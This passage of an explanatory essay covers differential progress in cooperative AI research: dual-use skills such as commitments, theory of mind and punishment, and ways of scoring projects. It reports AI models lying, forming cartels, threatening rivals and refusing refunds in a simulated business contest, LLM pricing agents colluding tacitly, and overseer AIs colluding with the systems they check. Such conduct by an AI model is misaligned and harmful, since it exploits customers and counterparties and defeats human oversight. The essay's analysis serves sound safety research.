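# Differential progress in cooperative AI research: how researchers weigh risk when choosing directions and publications

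## What differential progress means in cooperative AI

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems, people and institutions with different goals can reach outcomes that are better for all of them. Differential progress is the policy of advancing beneficial or protective capabilities faster than harmful ones. Cooperative AI researchers have adopted this policy because many of the skills they study can also cause harm. For example, an AI system that can make binding commitments can use them to make threats as well as promises.

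*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, gave the field its name and first agenda. It called on AI researchers to treat cooperation as a distinct class of problems and identified four things that cooperation tends to need: understanding of others, communication, commitments and institutions.

### A social dilemma in numbers

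Suppose two firms each have an AI agent that draws on the same computing cluster. Each agent can hold back (cooperate) or grab all it can (defect). The first number in each cell is what agent A's firm gets, and the second is what agent B's firm gets.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all would be better off if all cooperated.

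Each agent here has done exactly what its owner wanted. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend for it, would therefore not help by itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, opens its introductory course with this point in *What is Cooperative AI?*.

If A gains the ability to bind itself, in a way that B can check, to cooperate if and only if B does, B can choose only between mutual cooperation, worth 3, and mutual defection, worth 1. B cooperates and both get 3, although neither's goals have changed. Economists call this a credible commitment, meaning a promise or threat that others have reason to believe the maker will carry out.

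Researchers use the term cooperative intelligence for an agent's ability to achieve its own goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many settings and partners. The agent's own goals matter because an agent that always cooperates is good for its partners but scores 0 against every defector, and few firms would want to run it. For this reason, in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks researchers to distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism and to look for behaviour that holds up even when some of the other agents try to exploit it. The foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of the same course, treats the formal definition of a cooperative agent as an open research problem and includes an exercise in which students try to write one.

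Cooperative AI research also distinguishes a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025), by Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation, illustrates this with the difference between being able to deceive and being inclined to. The two are easy to confuse when judging an agent by its behaviour. Tilli points out that agents built on current language models are not very strategic, so one that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may simply have failed to pursue the gain from defecting. A more competent successor might defect, so the first agent's cooperation is not reliable evidence of a propensity to cooperate.

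### Why the order of arrival matters

The idea of differential progress is older than cooperative AI and began as an argument about dangerous technologies in general. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks* uses a common illustration, which compares the arrival of fast cars with the arrival of seat belts. Society ends up with both, but the number of people who die on the roads in the meantime depends on how long people drive fast cars before seat belts arrive.

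The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy "differential technological development" in 2002, in *Existential Risks*, though later writers often credit his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that if a technology could be very profitable and needs no rare materials or large factories, some independent power will probably develop it even if others ban it. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. People still have some influence over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over which comes first. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as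 long as possible.

Bostrom's list of technologies to hasten included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He granted that it had dangers, but thought humanity would have to face them at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help with other risks. Twenty years later, advocates of the same strategy were naming AI among the technologies whose risks the strategy should help contain. The strategy doesn't help people decide which technologies to hasten and which to slow, so they have to use their own judgement.

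Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviews the history of technology bans in *Differential Technology Development*. Their record is more mixed than Bostrom's argument suggests, though none of the bans he examined was completely effective. Sandberg counts American controls on the export of encryption in the 1990s as a failure, because code crosses borders too easily. By contrast, the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons came before anyone had used them in battle, and it has had broad support since. In his account, bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap and light, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved.

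A training method for AI agents looks more like encryption than like a uranium plant in how hard it would be to ban. But Sandberg also notes that research is more sensitive to bans than technologies are, because researchers mostly work in the open, in organisations that try to obey the law and want funding and prestige. If that is right, it may be possible to delay research even where nobody could stop the technology permanently.

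Sandberg discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability unless research effectively ceases. Even if this is true, the order in which capabilities arrive is still open. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines or antibiotics had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, the New World might have escaped its great pandemics. This thought experiment makes it plausible that order matters a great deal, but it doesn't show whether anyone in the fifteenth century could have seen the better order and brought it about.

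### Speed against direction

Owen Cotton-Barratt's lecture notes, *Differential progress and information hazards*, begin with a model in which progress has a single dimension and the yearly risk of disaster depends only on the level of progress society has reached. If *r*(*x*) is the yearly risk at level *x* and *v* is the speed of progress, the total exposure is the integral of *r*(*x*)/*v* over all the levels society passes through. Doubling the speed therefore halves the total exposure. If risk tails off once progress has gone far enough, the best plan in this model is to speed up progress.

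The conclusion changes when progress has more than one dimension, such as technology and the ability to coordinate. Total risk then depends on the path progress takes as well as its speed. To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and complete protection against it arrives in year 20, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year between.

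- Left alone, the ten exposed years carry a risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.
- If all progress goes twice as fast, the two arrive in years 5 and 10, and the five exposed years carry a risk of about 4.9%.
- If only the protection speeds up, and arrives in year 10 along with the danger, there are no exposed years and the risk is zero.
- If one line of research brings both forward by five years, the exposed period is still ten years long and the risk is still 9.6%. It just starts sooner.

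The last case is the difficult one for cooperative AI, because the same skill is often both helpful and harmful. Cotton-Barratt notes that some technologies both create and reduce risk, and that safe and dangerous versions of a future technology can currently seem to lie in almost the same direction. He finds it plausible that changing the direction of progress matters more than changing its speed and is also easier, but he lists whether it is easier as an open question. He also thinks people usually have better ways to speed up a technology than to slow one down, which is a reason to work on advancing protective technologies before trying to slow risky ones.

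### A proposal for funders and governments

For two decades the idea circulated mostly within a small community. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) tried to make it usable by research ministries and philanthropic funds. They distinguish three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Safety technologies modify a risky technology, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Defensive technologies protect people from it. Substitutes, such as low-emission energy, do the same job with less harm.

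Differential progress is useful in practice only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and someone can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are "sometimes viable", and they present the approach as one of several ways to think about governing innovation. The peer-reviewed version of their preprint appeared in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*. In the post announcing the preprint, they said they had also considered the name "differential progress" and saw merit in extending the idea beyond devices to methods, techniques and the design of institutions. Cooperative AI needs this wider sense because much of what the field produces is theory, training methods and tests.

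### How the idea entered cooperative AI

The foundation dates from 2021, according to its advertisement for a chief executive officer, and began with a $15 million commitment from the donor Macroscopic Ventures. On 10 March 2022, half a year before the Sandbrink preprint, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin gave a seminar titled *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022). Clifton was a research analyst at the foundation and a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he worked on possible causes of conflict involving AI systems. Martin was a doctoral student at King's College London. They argued that skills that help an agent perform well among other agents can be bad for social welfare, including skills central to cooperation. To benefit everyone, they said, the foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly raise social welfare and be wary of those that are dangerously dual-use,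 meaning that they can serve both good and harmful ends. They called this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence" and added that nobody could tell whether it was happening without a way to define and measure it. They presented some early work on doing so.

The Cooperative AI Foundation then wrote the phrase into its mission. Its mission page calls for "significant progress on cooperative capabilities" relative to progress on dual-use ones, and defines cooperative capabilities as those that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments. The ability to make commitments therefore does not qualify merely because it helps two agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. It would also have to do good in settings where one agent can use it to threaten another. Because the standard is relative, a project that advances both kinds of capability can still count as differential progress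 if it advances the cooperative kind sufficiently more, though the mission page gives no figure or procedure for deciding how much more is enough.

On the same page, the foundation asks whether a piece of work is likely to happen without its support. This is a question about the project's counterfactual effect, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Counterfactual effect matters for risky work too. A researcher who holds back a dangerous method that three other groups are about to publish delays it very little.

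### The practice, as the foundation teaches it

Since then the foundation has included the subject in its *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, an eight-week online course that last ran from July to August 2026. "Back-fire risks" is the seventh of its eight topics. The version on the website of BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has a unit on the subject called "Differential Progress in Cooperative AI".

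In *Back-fire Risks*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks what differential development would look like in cooperative AI and admits that the question "does not yet have a clear answer". Part of the difficulty is foresight. Before the first car accidents, it might have been hard to see that seat belts would matter, and the worst accidents among advanced AI agents have not happened yet either. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, one of its research priorities, the foundation goes further and invites proposals on to what extent, if any, the differential development of beneficial cooperative capabilities is possible. The field is therefore following a strategy while still funding research into whether it can work. That is defensible, since researchers have to choose projects in the meantime, but it is a reason to keep expectations low.

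According to the course, people in the field for now actively consider risk whenever they choose a research direction or make a decision about publication. Carrying out and publishing research, or deploying a technology, is often irreversible, so the foundation advises them to err on the side of caution and to consult safety-oriented peers when a direction might increase risk.

The whole description is two sentences of teaching material. The foundation gives no survey of how many researchers work this way and no case in which the habit changed a decision, so the description is best read as testimony from people who know the field well, mixed with advice. It also applies the idea on a much smaller scale than Bostrom did. He was thinking about whole technologies and the policies that might speed or slow them, while a researcher decides about a single paper that might advance some capability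 by a few months, usually without knowing whether that would be good or bad.

Anyone who tries to follow the advice has to answer three questions. Is this direction risky, given that the same skill may help in one setting and harm in another? Can anyone undo the work if it turns out to have been a mistake? Whose judgement should count when the researcher, the funder and the peers disagree about the first two questions?

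## How skills for cooperation can cause harm

Whether a research direction is risky depends on what agents can do with the skills it gives them. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Allan Dafoe and his co-authors describe three kinds of downside. Cooperation can harm the people it leaves out. An agent that learns to cooperate may also get better at coercion, which means using threats or force to get something from others. And because cooperation often rests on punishment and rivalry, it may be hard to teach an agent to cooperate without also teaching it to coerce and compete.

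These worries apply more to some skills than to others, so it helps to examine each skill separately and look for the step at which it starts to cause harm.

### Promises and threats

Two agents have 10 to divide, and each names a demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Neither has an advantage, so suppose they normally settle on 5 each.

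Now suppose A can bind itself to "8 or nothing", in a way that B can see and A cannot undo. B gets 2 if it asks for 2 and 0 if it asks for more, so it asks for 2. A has gained 3 and B has lost 3. But B may also be able to bind itself. If both commit to 8 before seeing what the other is doing, their demands total 16 and both get 0.

| | B waits | B binds itself to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
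| **A binds itself to 8** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

This has the structure of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. An agent does better to bind itself if the other waits, and to wait if the other binds. If B binds with probability *q*, A gets 8(1 − *q*) on average by binding and 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* by waiting, and these are equal when *q* is 0.6. So if neither can see the other's choice and both reason alike, each binds 60% of the time. Both bind, and get nothing, 36% of the time. Each gets 3.2 on average, compared with 5 if neither could bind itself.

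In the game of Chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is watching, as long as he does it first. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda of the Effective Altruism Foundation by Jesse Clifton, who later gave the 2022 seminar on differential progress, discusses a similar problem with AI. AI systems, or the people overseeing them, may want to make certain commitments as soon as possible to improve their bargaining position, such as committing to carry out a threat if the other side does not meet their demands. Clifton calls this a commitment race, following a 2019 post by Daniel Kokotajlo. An agent that waits to find out what the other side wants may be too late, so it has a reason to commit while knowing very little. If both agents do this, they can lock themselves into a fight that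 neither would have chosen.

Transparency could make dangerous commitments either less or more likely. Clifton points out that a country that monitors another closely will probably notice if the other starts to build a doomsday device. But transparency also makes such commitments worth making. In a game of chicken, a driver has little reason to throw out the steering wheel unless the other driver can see it. Clifton leaves open the question of when each effect dominates.

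In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, the ability to make commitments only helped. The two cases differ in how the commitment affects the other party. Compared with having no commitment, it raised B's payoff from 1 to 3 there but lowers it from 5 to 2 here. B could also use the device to protect itself, by committing in advance to refuse anything below 5. If A sees this in time, it can do no better than ask for 5.

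The ability to make binding promises could do considerable good. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, mention the hypothesis that Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing power, and that Russia might have removed this motive if it had been able to commit not to expand. Clifton imagines two countries that dispute a territory and trust the same war simulator. They could avoid war by awarding the territory through a random draw, with each country's odds matching its simulated chance of winning the war, provided both could commit to accepting the result.

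Hammond and colleagues describe several ways that credible commitments can cause harm. Ransomware works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment, because victims are then more likely to pay. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. It could deter an attack only because nobody could easily call it off, which also meant that a false alarm might have been fatal. Hammond and colleagues add that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to a machine.

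Human societies have dealt with this partly by choosing which commitments to enforce. Courts uphold contracts, which has greatly benefited trade. But Clifton notes that the law typically doesn't let someone make a threat credible by publicly asking to go to prison if he fails to carry it out. An AI agent that could bind itself to anything would not be limited in this way. His agenda also includes the question of how much would change if everyone had this ability.

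### Understanding and manipulation

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, helps an agent tell which offers its partner would accept, so they don't miss deals that both would want. But the agent can also use it to work out the least its partner would accept, and offer no more than that.

To see how the two come apart, suppose A makes B a single take-it-or-leave-it offer out of 10. B has a fallback if it walks away, worth 1 to some partners and 4 to others, and it takes any offer that matches its fallback. (The numbers are invented.)

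- If four partners in five have the weak fallback, an A that can't tell them apart does best by offering everyone 1. It keeps 9 in 80% of cases, or 7.2 on average, against a certain 6 if it offers everyone 4. Every fifth deal fails. An A that can read its partners offers the strong ones 4, keeps 6 where it would have had nothing, and leaves no partner worse off.
- If the two kinds are equally common, offering everyone 1 brings only 4.5 on average, so an A that can't tell them apart plays safe and offers everyone 4. An A that can read its partners cuts its offer to the weak ones from 4 to 1. It takes 3 from each of them, and no new deals result.

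An agent with the same skill and the same goal can create value or only transfer it, depending on who its partners are. A researcher developing the skill will rarely know who those partners will be.

Manipulation starts when an agent uses its understanding of another agent's mind to change what that agent believes, instead of to find out what it wants. Dafoe and colleagues point out that an agent which learns to cooperate with partners whose interests partly conflict with its own must learn to send messages that others accept as honest, and to tell honesty from deception in the messages it receives. Someone who wants to deceive needs the same abilities. Understanding a target's weaknesses also helps anyone who wants to coerce it.

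The Cooperative AI Foundation teaches this topic with Street's *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024). Street sees further risks if language models become more accurate at theory of mind than their users or other people who encounter them. Risks also arise if the models can follow more layers of it, as in "she thinks that he believes that I want to leave". On this view, much of the danger comes from the gap in ability between the parties. Two negotiators who read each other equally well can each see what the other is trying to do, but a person lacks this protection when a system understands her much better than she understands it.

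### Punishment and extortion

Norms need enforcement, so cooperation also involves the ability to punish, which the literature calls sanctioning. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, an agent facing a cooperator gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Suppose each agent can fine the other 3, but loses 1 itself when it does. An agent that expects to be fined for defecting then expects only 5 − 3 = 2 from it, which is less than 3, so both agents cooperate and get 3 each, without either imposing a fine.

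But A can also threaten to fine B unless B hands over 2 of its 3. B keeps 1 if it complies and is left with 0 if it refuses, so it complies, and A ends up with 5. A has the same ability to impose the same fine as before, but now threatens to use it if B keeps its own share rather than if B defects.

Both uses also depend on commitment. Fining B lowers A's own payoff by 1, so once B has defected or refused to pay, A would do better not to fine B. If A can bind itself to punish, both the norm and the extortion become credible. This is a reason to be cautious about judging each skill separately, since a modest ability to punish becomes more dangerous in an agent that can also commit.

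Coercion can also support cooperation, so ruling out all coercive abilities in agents would be a mistake. Dafoe and colleagues give legal contracts as an example of punishment that helps people cooperate, because each party accepts in advance a penalty for breaking the agreement. Many people also think that a working state needs a monopoly on violence. Whether such coercion is acceptable depends mostly on who holds the power and under what rules, and research on an agent's skills doesn't settle either question.

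The Cooperative AI Foundation extends the argument to essentially every ability that gives influence over others, including opponent shaping (steering how another agent learns). A misaligned system would be much more dangerous if it were good at influencing others. The foundation considers this a good reason to be very careful about advancing such abilities while nobody is confident of solving alignment.

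There is now some evidence that developers can produce coercive behaviour unintentionally. A good cooperator has to be hard to exploit, so it is reasonable to train agents to resist hostile ones. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that after Anthropic introduced such training, its Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training combined with some business-specific training, and it disappeared when the company left both out for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because both were involved, it is hard to say how much came from learning to resist exploitation, but the behaviour is close to what Dafoe and his co-authors feared in 2020.

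### Agreement and collusion

Communication lets agents make agreements, which can benefit everyone involved while harming others. In the simplest case, sellers who can talk to each other agree to charge more.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) put five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, in a simulated metals market for 30 rounds. Each lot of metal was worth 80 dollars to each seller and 100 to each buyer, so the competitive price was 90. The researchers ran ten sessions in which each seller could send a message to all the other sellers every round, and ten in which sellers could not communicate. The prompt did not suggest using the messages to collude.

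With messages, the sellers' private reasoning contained more attempts at coordination, as scored by another language model. The sellers consistently asked for more than 90, and their asking prices moved closer together. Without messages, sellers stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds.

The message channel made the sellers try to collude, but there is only weak evidence that buyers paid more as a result. The average trade went through at 90.52 with messages and 87.71 without, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The sellers' total profit was lower with messages, at about 451 against 613, though these intervals also overlap. More worryingly, the average price rose to 96.26 when the prompt included a message from the chief executive telling the sellers that they would be decommissioned if they didn't keep up their profit margins. Adding an overseer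 who read their messages and could punish collusion left the price at 96.16, although the overseer had brought it down to 86.24 when there was no message from the chief executive.

### When cooperation itself is the harm

Many institutions depend on certain people not cooperating with each other, such as sellers in a market. Dafoe and colleagues' examples of harmful cooperation include students who share answers in an exam and journal reviewers who ask authors for money. Hammond and colleagues point out that many promising AI safety methods also rely on AI systems not cooperating, for example when one system oversees another or searches for its weaknesses. If the two learn to collude without anyone noticing, the oversight or testing may be worth little. There were real cases of unsanctioned coordination among AI agents in the past year, and Anderson expects developers to struggle to get the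 benefits of cooperation while avoiding both collusion and conflict.

Competitors can collude without communicating. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated a market of four competing firms, each with a language model setting its price. The models saw the last 20 rounds of prices and their own sales and profits, but could not communicate with each other. Lee instructed them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention competitors' strategies or coordination. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running 20 games of 200 rounds for each.

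Each unit cost a firm 1.00 to make. The competitive price, at which no firm could gain by changing its own price, was 1.33, and the price that would maximise the four firms' joint profit was 2.05. If all four charged 2.05, each earned 0.20 a round, compared with 0.08 at the competitive price. But if three firms held to 2.05 and the fourth cut its price to 1.50, the fourth earned 0.34 and the others earned only 0.08 each. The firms therefore faced a social dilemma, and from their point of view keeping prices high was cooperation. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds of the games in which all four firms used the same model. The second column gives the share of the possible gain from collusion that the firms captured, where 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits.

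| Model in all four firms | Share of the gain from collusion | Average price | Games near monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 | 16 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 | 4 of 20 |

Two of the four models therefore cooperated well enough to take most of the monopoly profit at customers' expense, without communicating. Mixing models in one market made no significant difference overall, though firms captured only 2% of the gain in the market with one firm per model. Gemini always opened with the highest price, and adding it to a market tended to raise prices. But it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when they shared a market, because they priced slightly below it. A regulator who punished the firm that raised the price would therefore punish the one that gained least of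 these three.

The ranking comes from a single simulated market and from each provider's cheapest model, with reasoning turned down as far as possible, so it is weak evidence about the companies' best systems. Lee calls the tendency to collude a property of the model, but other experiments suggest that it has other causes too. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that it also depends on how a seller uses the model. Agents that set one price each round from the raw price history could keep prices high against copies of themselves, whereas agents that worked from summaries, and only occasionally issued a set of probabilities over prices, moved towards the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a prompt stressing long-run profit led to substantially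 higher prices than one stressing that lower prices sell more, though neither told the agents to collude. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), tacit collusion weakens when the agents differ, though a difference in model size alone has little effect.

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory concerns simpler software. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research by Assad and others which found that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. Lee notes that margins in those places rose only after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if the algorithms were learning not to undercut each other.

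### Why collusion has no clean boundary

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion, which makes it hard for researchers to promote one and screen out the other. Hammond and colleagues explain why the usual definition of collusion, secretive cooperation at the expense of others, fits AI systems badly. It may make no sense to say that a simple trading algorithm intends to collude. Economists separate explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they don't, but AI agents may communicate in forms that people wouldn't recognise, or act alike because they were produced by the same process. The law may not yet forbid what they do. The agents also don't need to be rivals who gain by working together, because systems that already share a goal can cooperate towards something that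 people don't want.

Lee's results show how several obvious tests for collusion fail:

- **High prices.** GPT-5 nano charged the highest average price of all, well above the monopoly level, and earned less than it would have by competing. Its prices drifted without ever settling. Customers paid more than they would have under successful collusion, but it's hard to find any cooperation in it.
- **What the agents write.** In four games the Gemini agents got stuck at 3.00, the price they had all opened with, and made less than half the competitive profit. They described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. DeepSeek agents whose prices had fallen to about the competitive level described that as tacit collusion.
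- **Punishing a firm that cuts its price.** Economists often take this as the signature of tacit collusion, since it explains why nobody undercuts. But after the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about one time in five. Strictly applied, this test would clear many of the markets in which customers were paying close to the monopoly price.

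Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because collusion has a particular meaning in competition law. They write instead about prices above the competitive level. That makes sense in a market, where economists can calculate a competitive price, but there may be no such benchmark when two AI agents share information while working on the same software. To call that collusion, someone has to decide who else has a stake in the outcome and whether the agents should have been working independently, and examining the agents alone can't settle those questions.

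### Whether the good outweighs the harm

The benefits of cooperative skills may still outweigh these harms. Dafoe and colleagues propose, as a working hypothesis, that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate will tend to leave people better off overall. Their first argument is that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. They also think that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train end up about evenly matched, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. Finally, they argue from history that larger cooperative structures, from single cells to cities and states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones.

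The argument about cancelling out matters most for choosing research, but it only partly works. It holds only if both sides gain the skill. A company's negotiating agent and the customer it talks to do not train together, which is why Street's point about the gap between models and people matters. Even when both sides gain the skill, the effects need not cancel. In the division of 10, giving both agents the power to bind themselves cut each one's average from 5 to 3.2, because they sometimes destroyed the whole 10. Dafoe and his co-authors partly anticipate this. They say the argument is truest of coercion that merely moves wealth around, and for destructive abilities they rely on deterrence, citing nuclear weapons. But deterrence works only if the parties avoid mistaken and incompatible commitments, and commitment races make both more likely.

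The historical argument that cooperation tends to win out is weaker than it looks, because researchers can study only the structures that survived. Even if cooperation does win out over centuries, the few decades after a new skill appears could still be bad.

### "Someone will build them anyway"

People who work on cooperative AI respond to worries about dual use by arguing that the dangerous skills are coming anyway, as AI companies make their models better at persuading, predicting and negotiating. On this view, the field's job is to study these skills as they emerge and steer them towards good uses, and doing so adds little to the danger.

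This reply is convincing for some skills. Lee used ordinary commercial models with a prompt of a few sentences, and the models kept prices high without being taught to. Measuring collusion in models already on sale doesn't make them better at it, and regulators may learn something useful. The reply is much less convincing for a new method that would let an AI agent prove to a stranger that it is bound to carry out a threat. Hammond and colleagues expect there to be incentives to build systems that can make credible commitments, but the first group to publish a workable method could still bring such systems forward by years.

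The reply applies to a skill's benefits as well as its harms. If the skill would have arrived at the same time without the field's help, so would the cooperation it makes possible, and the researcher can't take credit for the promises while disowning the threats. To justify working on the skill itself, she has to show that her version will differ from the one that would otherwise have come, for instance by making promises easier to verify without doing the same for threats. The general observation that AI companies are moving fast doesn't support that claim, which is about a particular project.

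## Measuring whether a project helps more than it harms

To judge whether a project contributes to differential progress, researchers need to know how much it adds to skills that raise welfare across many settings and how much it adds to skills that are useful for causing harm. Clifton and Martin presented "early-stage work" on such a measure at their 2022 seminar, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's notice. The notice lists Zoe Cremer and José Hernández-Orallo as discussants but does not include the measure or any objections they raised.

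Three years later, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), including Clifton and Hernández-Orallo, gave a fuller definition in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

### Which settings count

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues build on a well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They define cooperative intelligence as the ability to do this with a wide range of partners too, counting only goals reached through mutual gains. Each of their tests combines a situation, such as haggling over a price, with a set of other agents. In some tests, most of the agents are copies of the one being tested, which shows whether they keep cooperating when a few other agents don't. In others, the agent is in the minority and has to pick up how the rest already cooperate. The score depends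 on the share of agents that end up cooperating with each other.

This avoids the old problem of comparing one party's welfare with another's, but only because the designers decide in advance which behaviour is cooperative. In one of their situations, a labour dispute, workers gain if enough of them strike. Strikers count as cooperating, although their employer bears the cost. Many people would accept that, but under the same kind of scoring, near-monopoly prices in Lee's simulated market would count as a success, because the four firms were cooperating and their customers were not players.

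Whether a skill counts as beneficial can depend on the settings chosen for the test. In the earlier examples, the ability to make binding commitments raised each agent's payoff from 1 to 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, but lowered the average payoff from 5 to 3.2 when two agents who could both bind themselves had to divide 10. A test with equal numbers of the two games would show an average gain of 0.1, but one with less than about 47% prisoner's dilemmas would show a loss. Nobody knows the right mix, because it depends on what AI agents will mostly be doing with each other in a few years.

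An average may also be the wrong measure. Clifton and Martin wanted skills that improve social welfare "robustly", and a skill that makes things worse in one common setting arguably fails that standard, however well it does elsewhere.

### Two projects compared

Suppose researchers score the same agents before and after two projects. Project A raises the agents' cooperation score by 12 points and their coercive skill score by 10. Project B raises cooperation by 5 points and coercive skill by 1. Let *w* be the number of cooperation points needed to offset one extra point of coercive skill. The net benefit of A is then 12 − 10*w*, and that of B is 5 − *w*.

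| | Project A | Project B | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of cooperation to coercion | 1.2 | 5 | B |
| Difference | 2 | 4 | B |
| Net benefit if *w* = 0.5 | 7 | 4.5 | A |
| Net benefit if *w* = 1 | 2 | 4 | B |
| Net benefit if *w* = 2 | −8 | 3 | B |

The two projects are equally good when 12 − 10*w* = 5 − *w*, which gives a *w* of 7/9, or about 0.78. A is better only if a point of harm has a weight below that.

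The ratio is useful for deciding whether to do a project at all. It equals the value of *w* at which the net benefit falls to zero, so A does more good than harm as long as *w* is below 1.2, and B as long as *w* is below 5. But the ratio doesn't reflect how large a project's effects are, so it is a bad way to choose between projects. A project that adds 0.05 points of cooperation and 0.01 of coercion has the same ratio as B, and one that adds 0.1 points of cooperation and no coercion has an infinite ratio.

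The difference takes size into account, but it assumes that *w* is 1, so it depends on how the tests are scored. If the coercion test had a maximum score of 50 instead of 100, A would add 5 points of coercive skill and B would add 0.5. The differences would then be 7 and 4.5, putting A ahead even though neither project has changed.

The ranking therefore depends on *w*, which the test scores don't determine. Part of *w* is a factual estimate of how likely people or AI systems are to use the extra coercive skill and how much damage they would do. The rest is a value judgement about how much harm to some people is acceptable in exchange for benefits to others. Two researchers who agree on every score will still choose different projects if one sets *w* at 0.6 and the other at 0.9. Researchers can choose from the scores alone only when one project adds at least as much cooperation as the other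 and no more harm.

### What would have happened anyway

These figures include all the changes, good and bad, that followed each project. To find a project's counterfactual effect, researchers have to subtract what others would have done without it. If *C* and *H* are the project's gains in cooperation and coercive skill, and *C*₀ and *H*₀ are the parts of those gains that would have happened anyway, the net benefit is (*C* − *C*₀) − *w*(*H* − *H*₀).

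Suppose AI companies would have produced 9 of A's 10 points of coercive skill anyway, as a by-product of making their models better negotiators, but only 4 of its 12 points of cooperation. Suppose also that another group was about to achieve 4 of B's 5 points of cooperation by a method that adds no coercive skill. Then A adds only 8 points of cooperation and 1 of coercive skill, while B adds 1 of each. A now has the better ratio (8 against 1) and the better difference (7 against 0), so it ranks above B for any value of *w*. The ranking has reversed without any change in how bad people think coercion is.

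If the forum post *Cooperative AI* is right that the potentially dangerous capabilities are being developed outside the field anyway, *H*₀ is large, but *C*₀ may be large too. If the companies would also have produced 11 of A's 12 points of cooperation, A adds only 1 point of cooperation and 1 of harm, and it loses its advantage over B.

Advances that would have happened anyway would also rarely have happened at the same time. A project that brings 10 points of coercive skill forward by three months adds 2.5 point-years of that skill. If the same project brings 12 points of cooperation forward by two years, it adds 24 point-years of benefit. This measure is closer to the original idea of differential progress, which was about the order in which advances arrive, but it requires a guess about dates as well as amounts.

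Nobody can observe what would have happened without a project, so *C*₀ and *H*₀ will always be estimates. Researchers can partly inform these estimates by checking whether AI models become more cooperative as they become more capable. If they do, much of the cooperation a project seems to add would have come without it.

### Whether general ability brings cooperation

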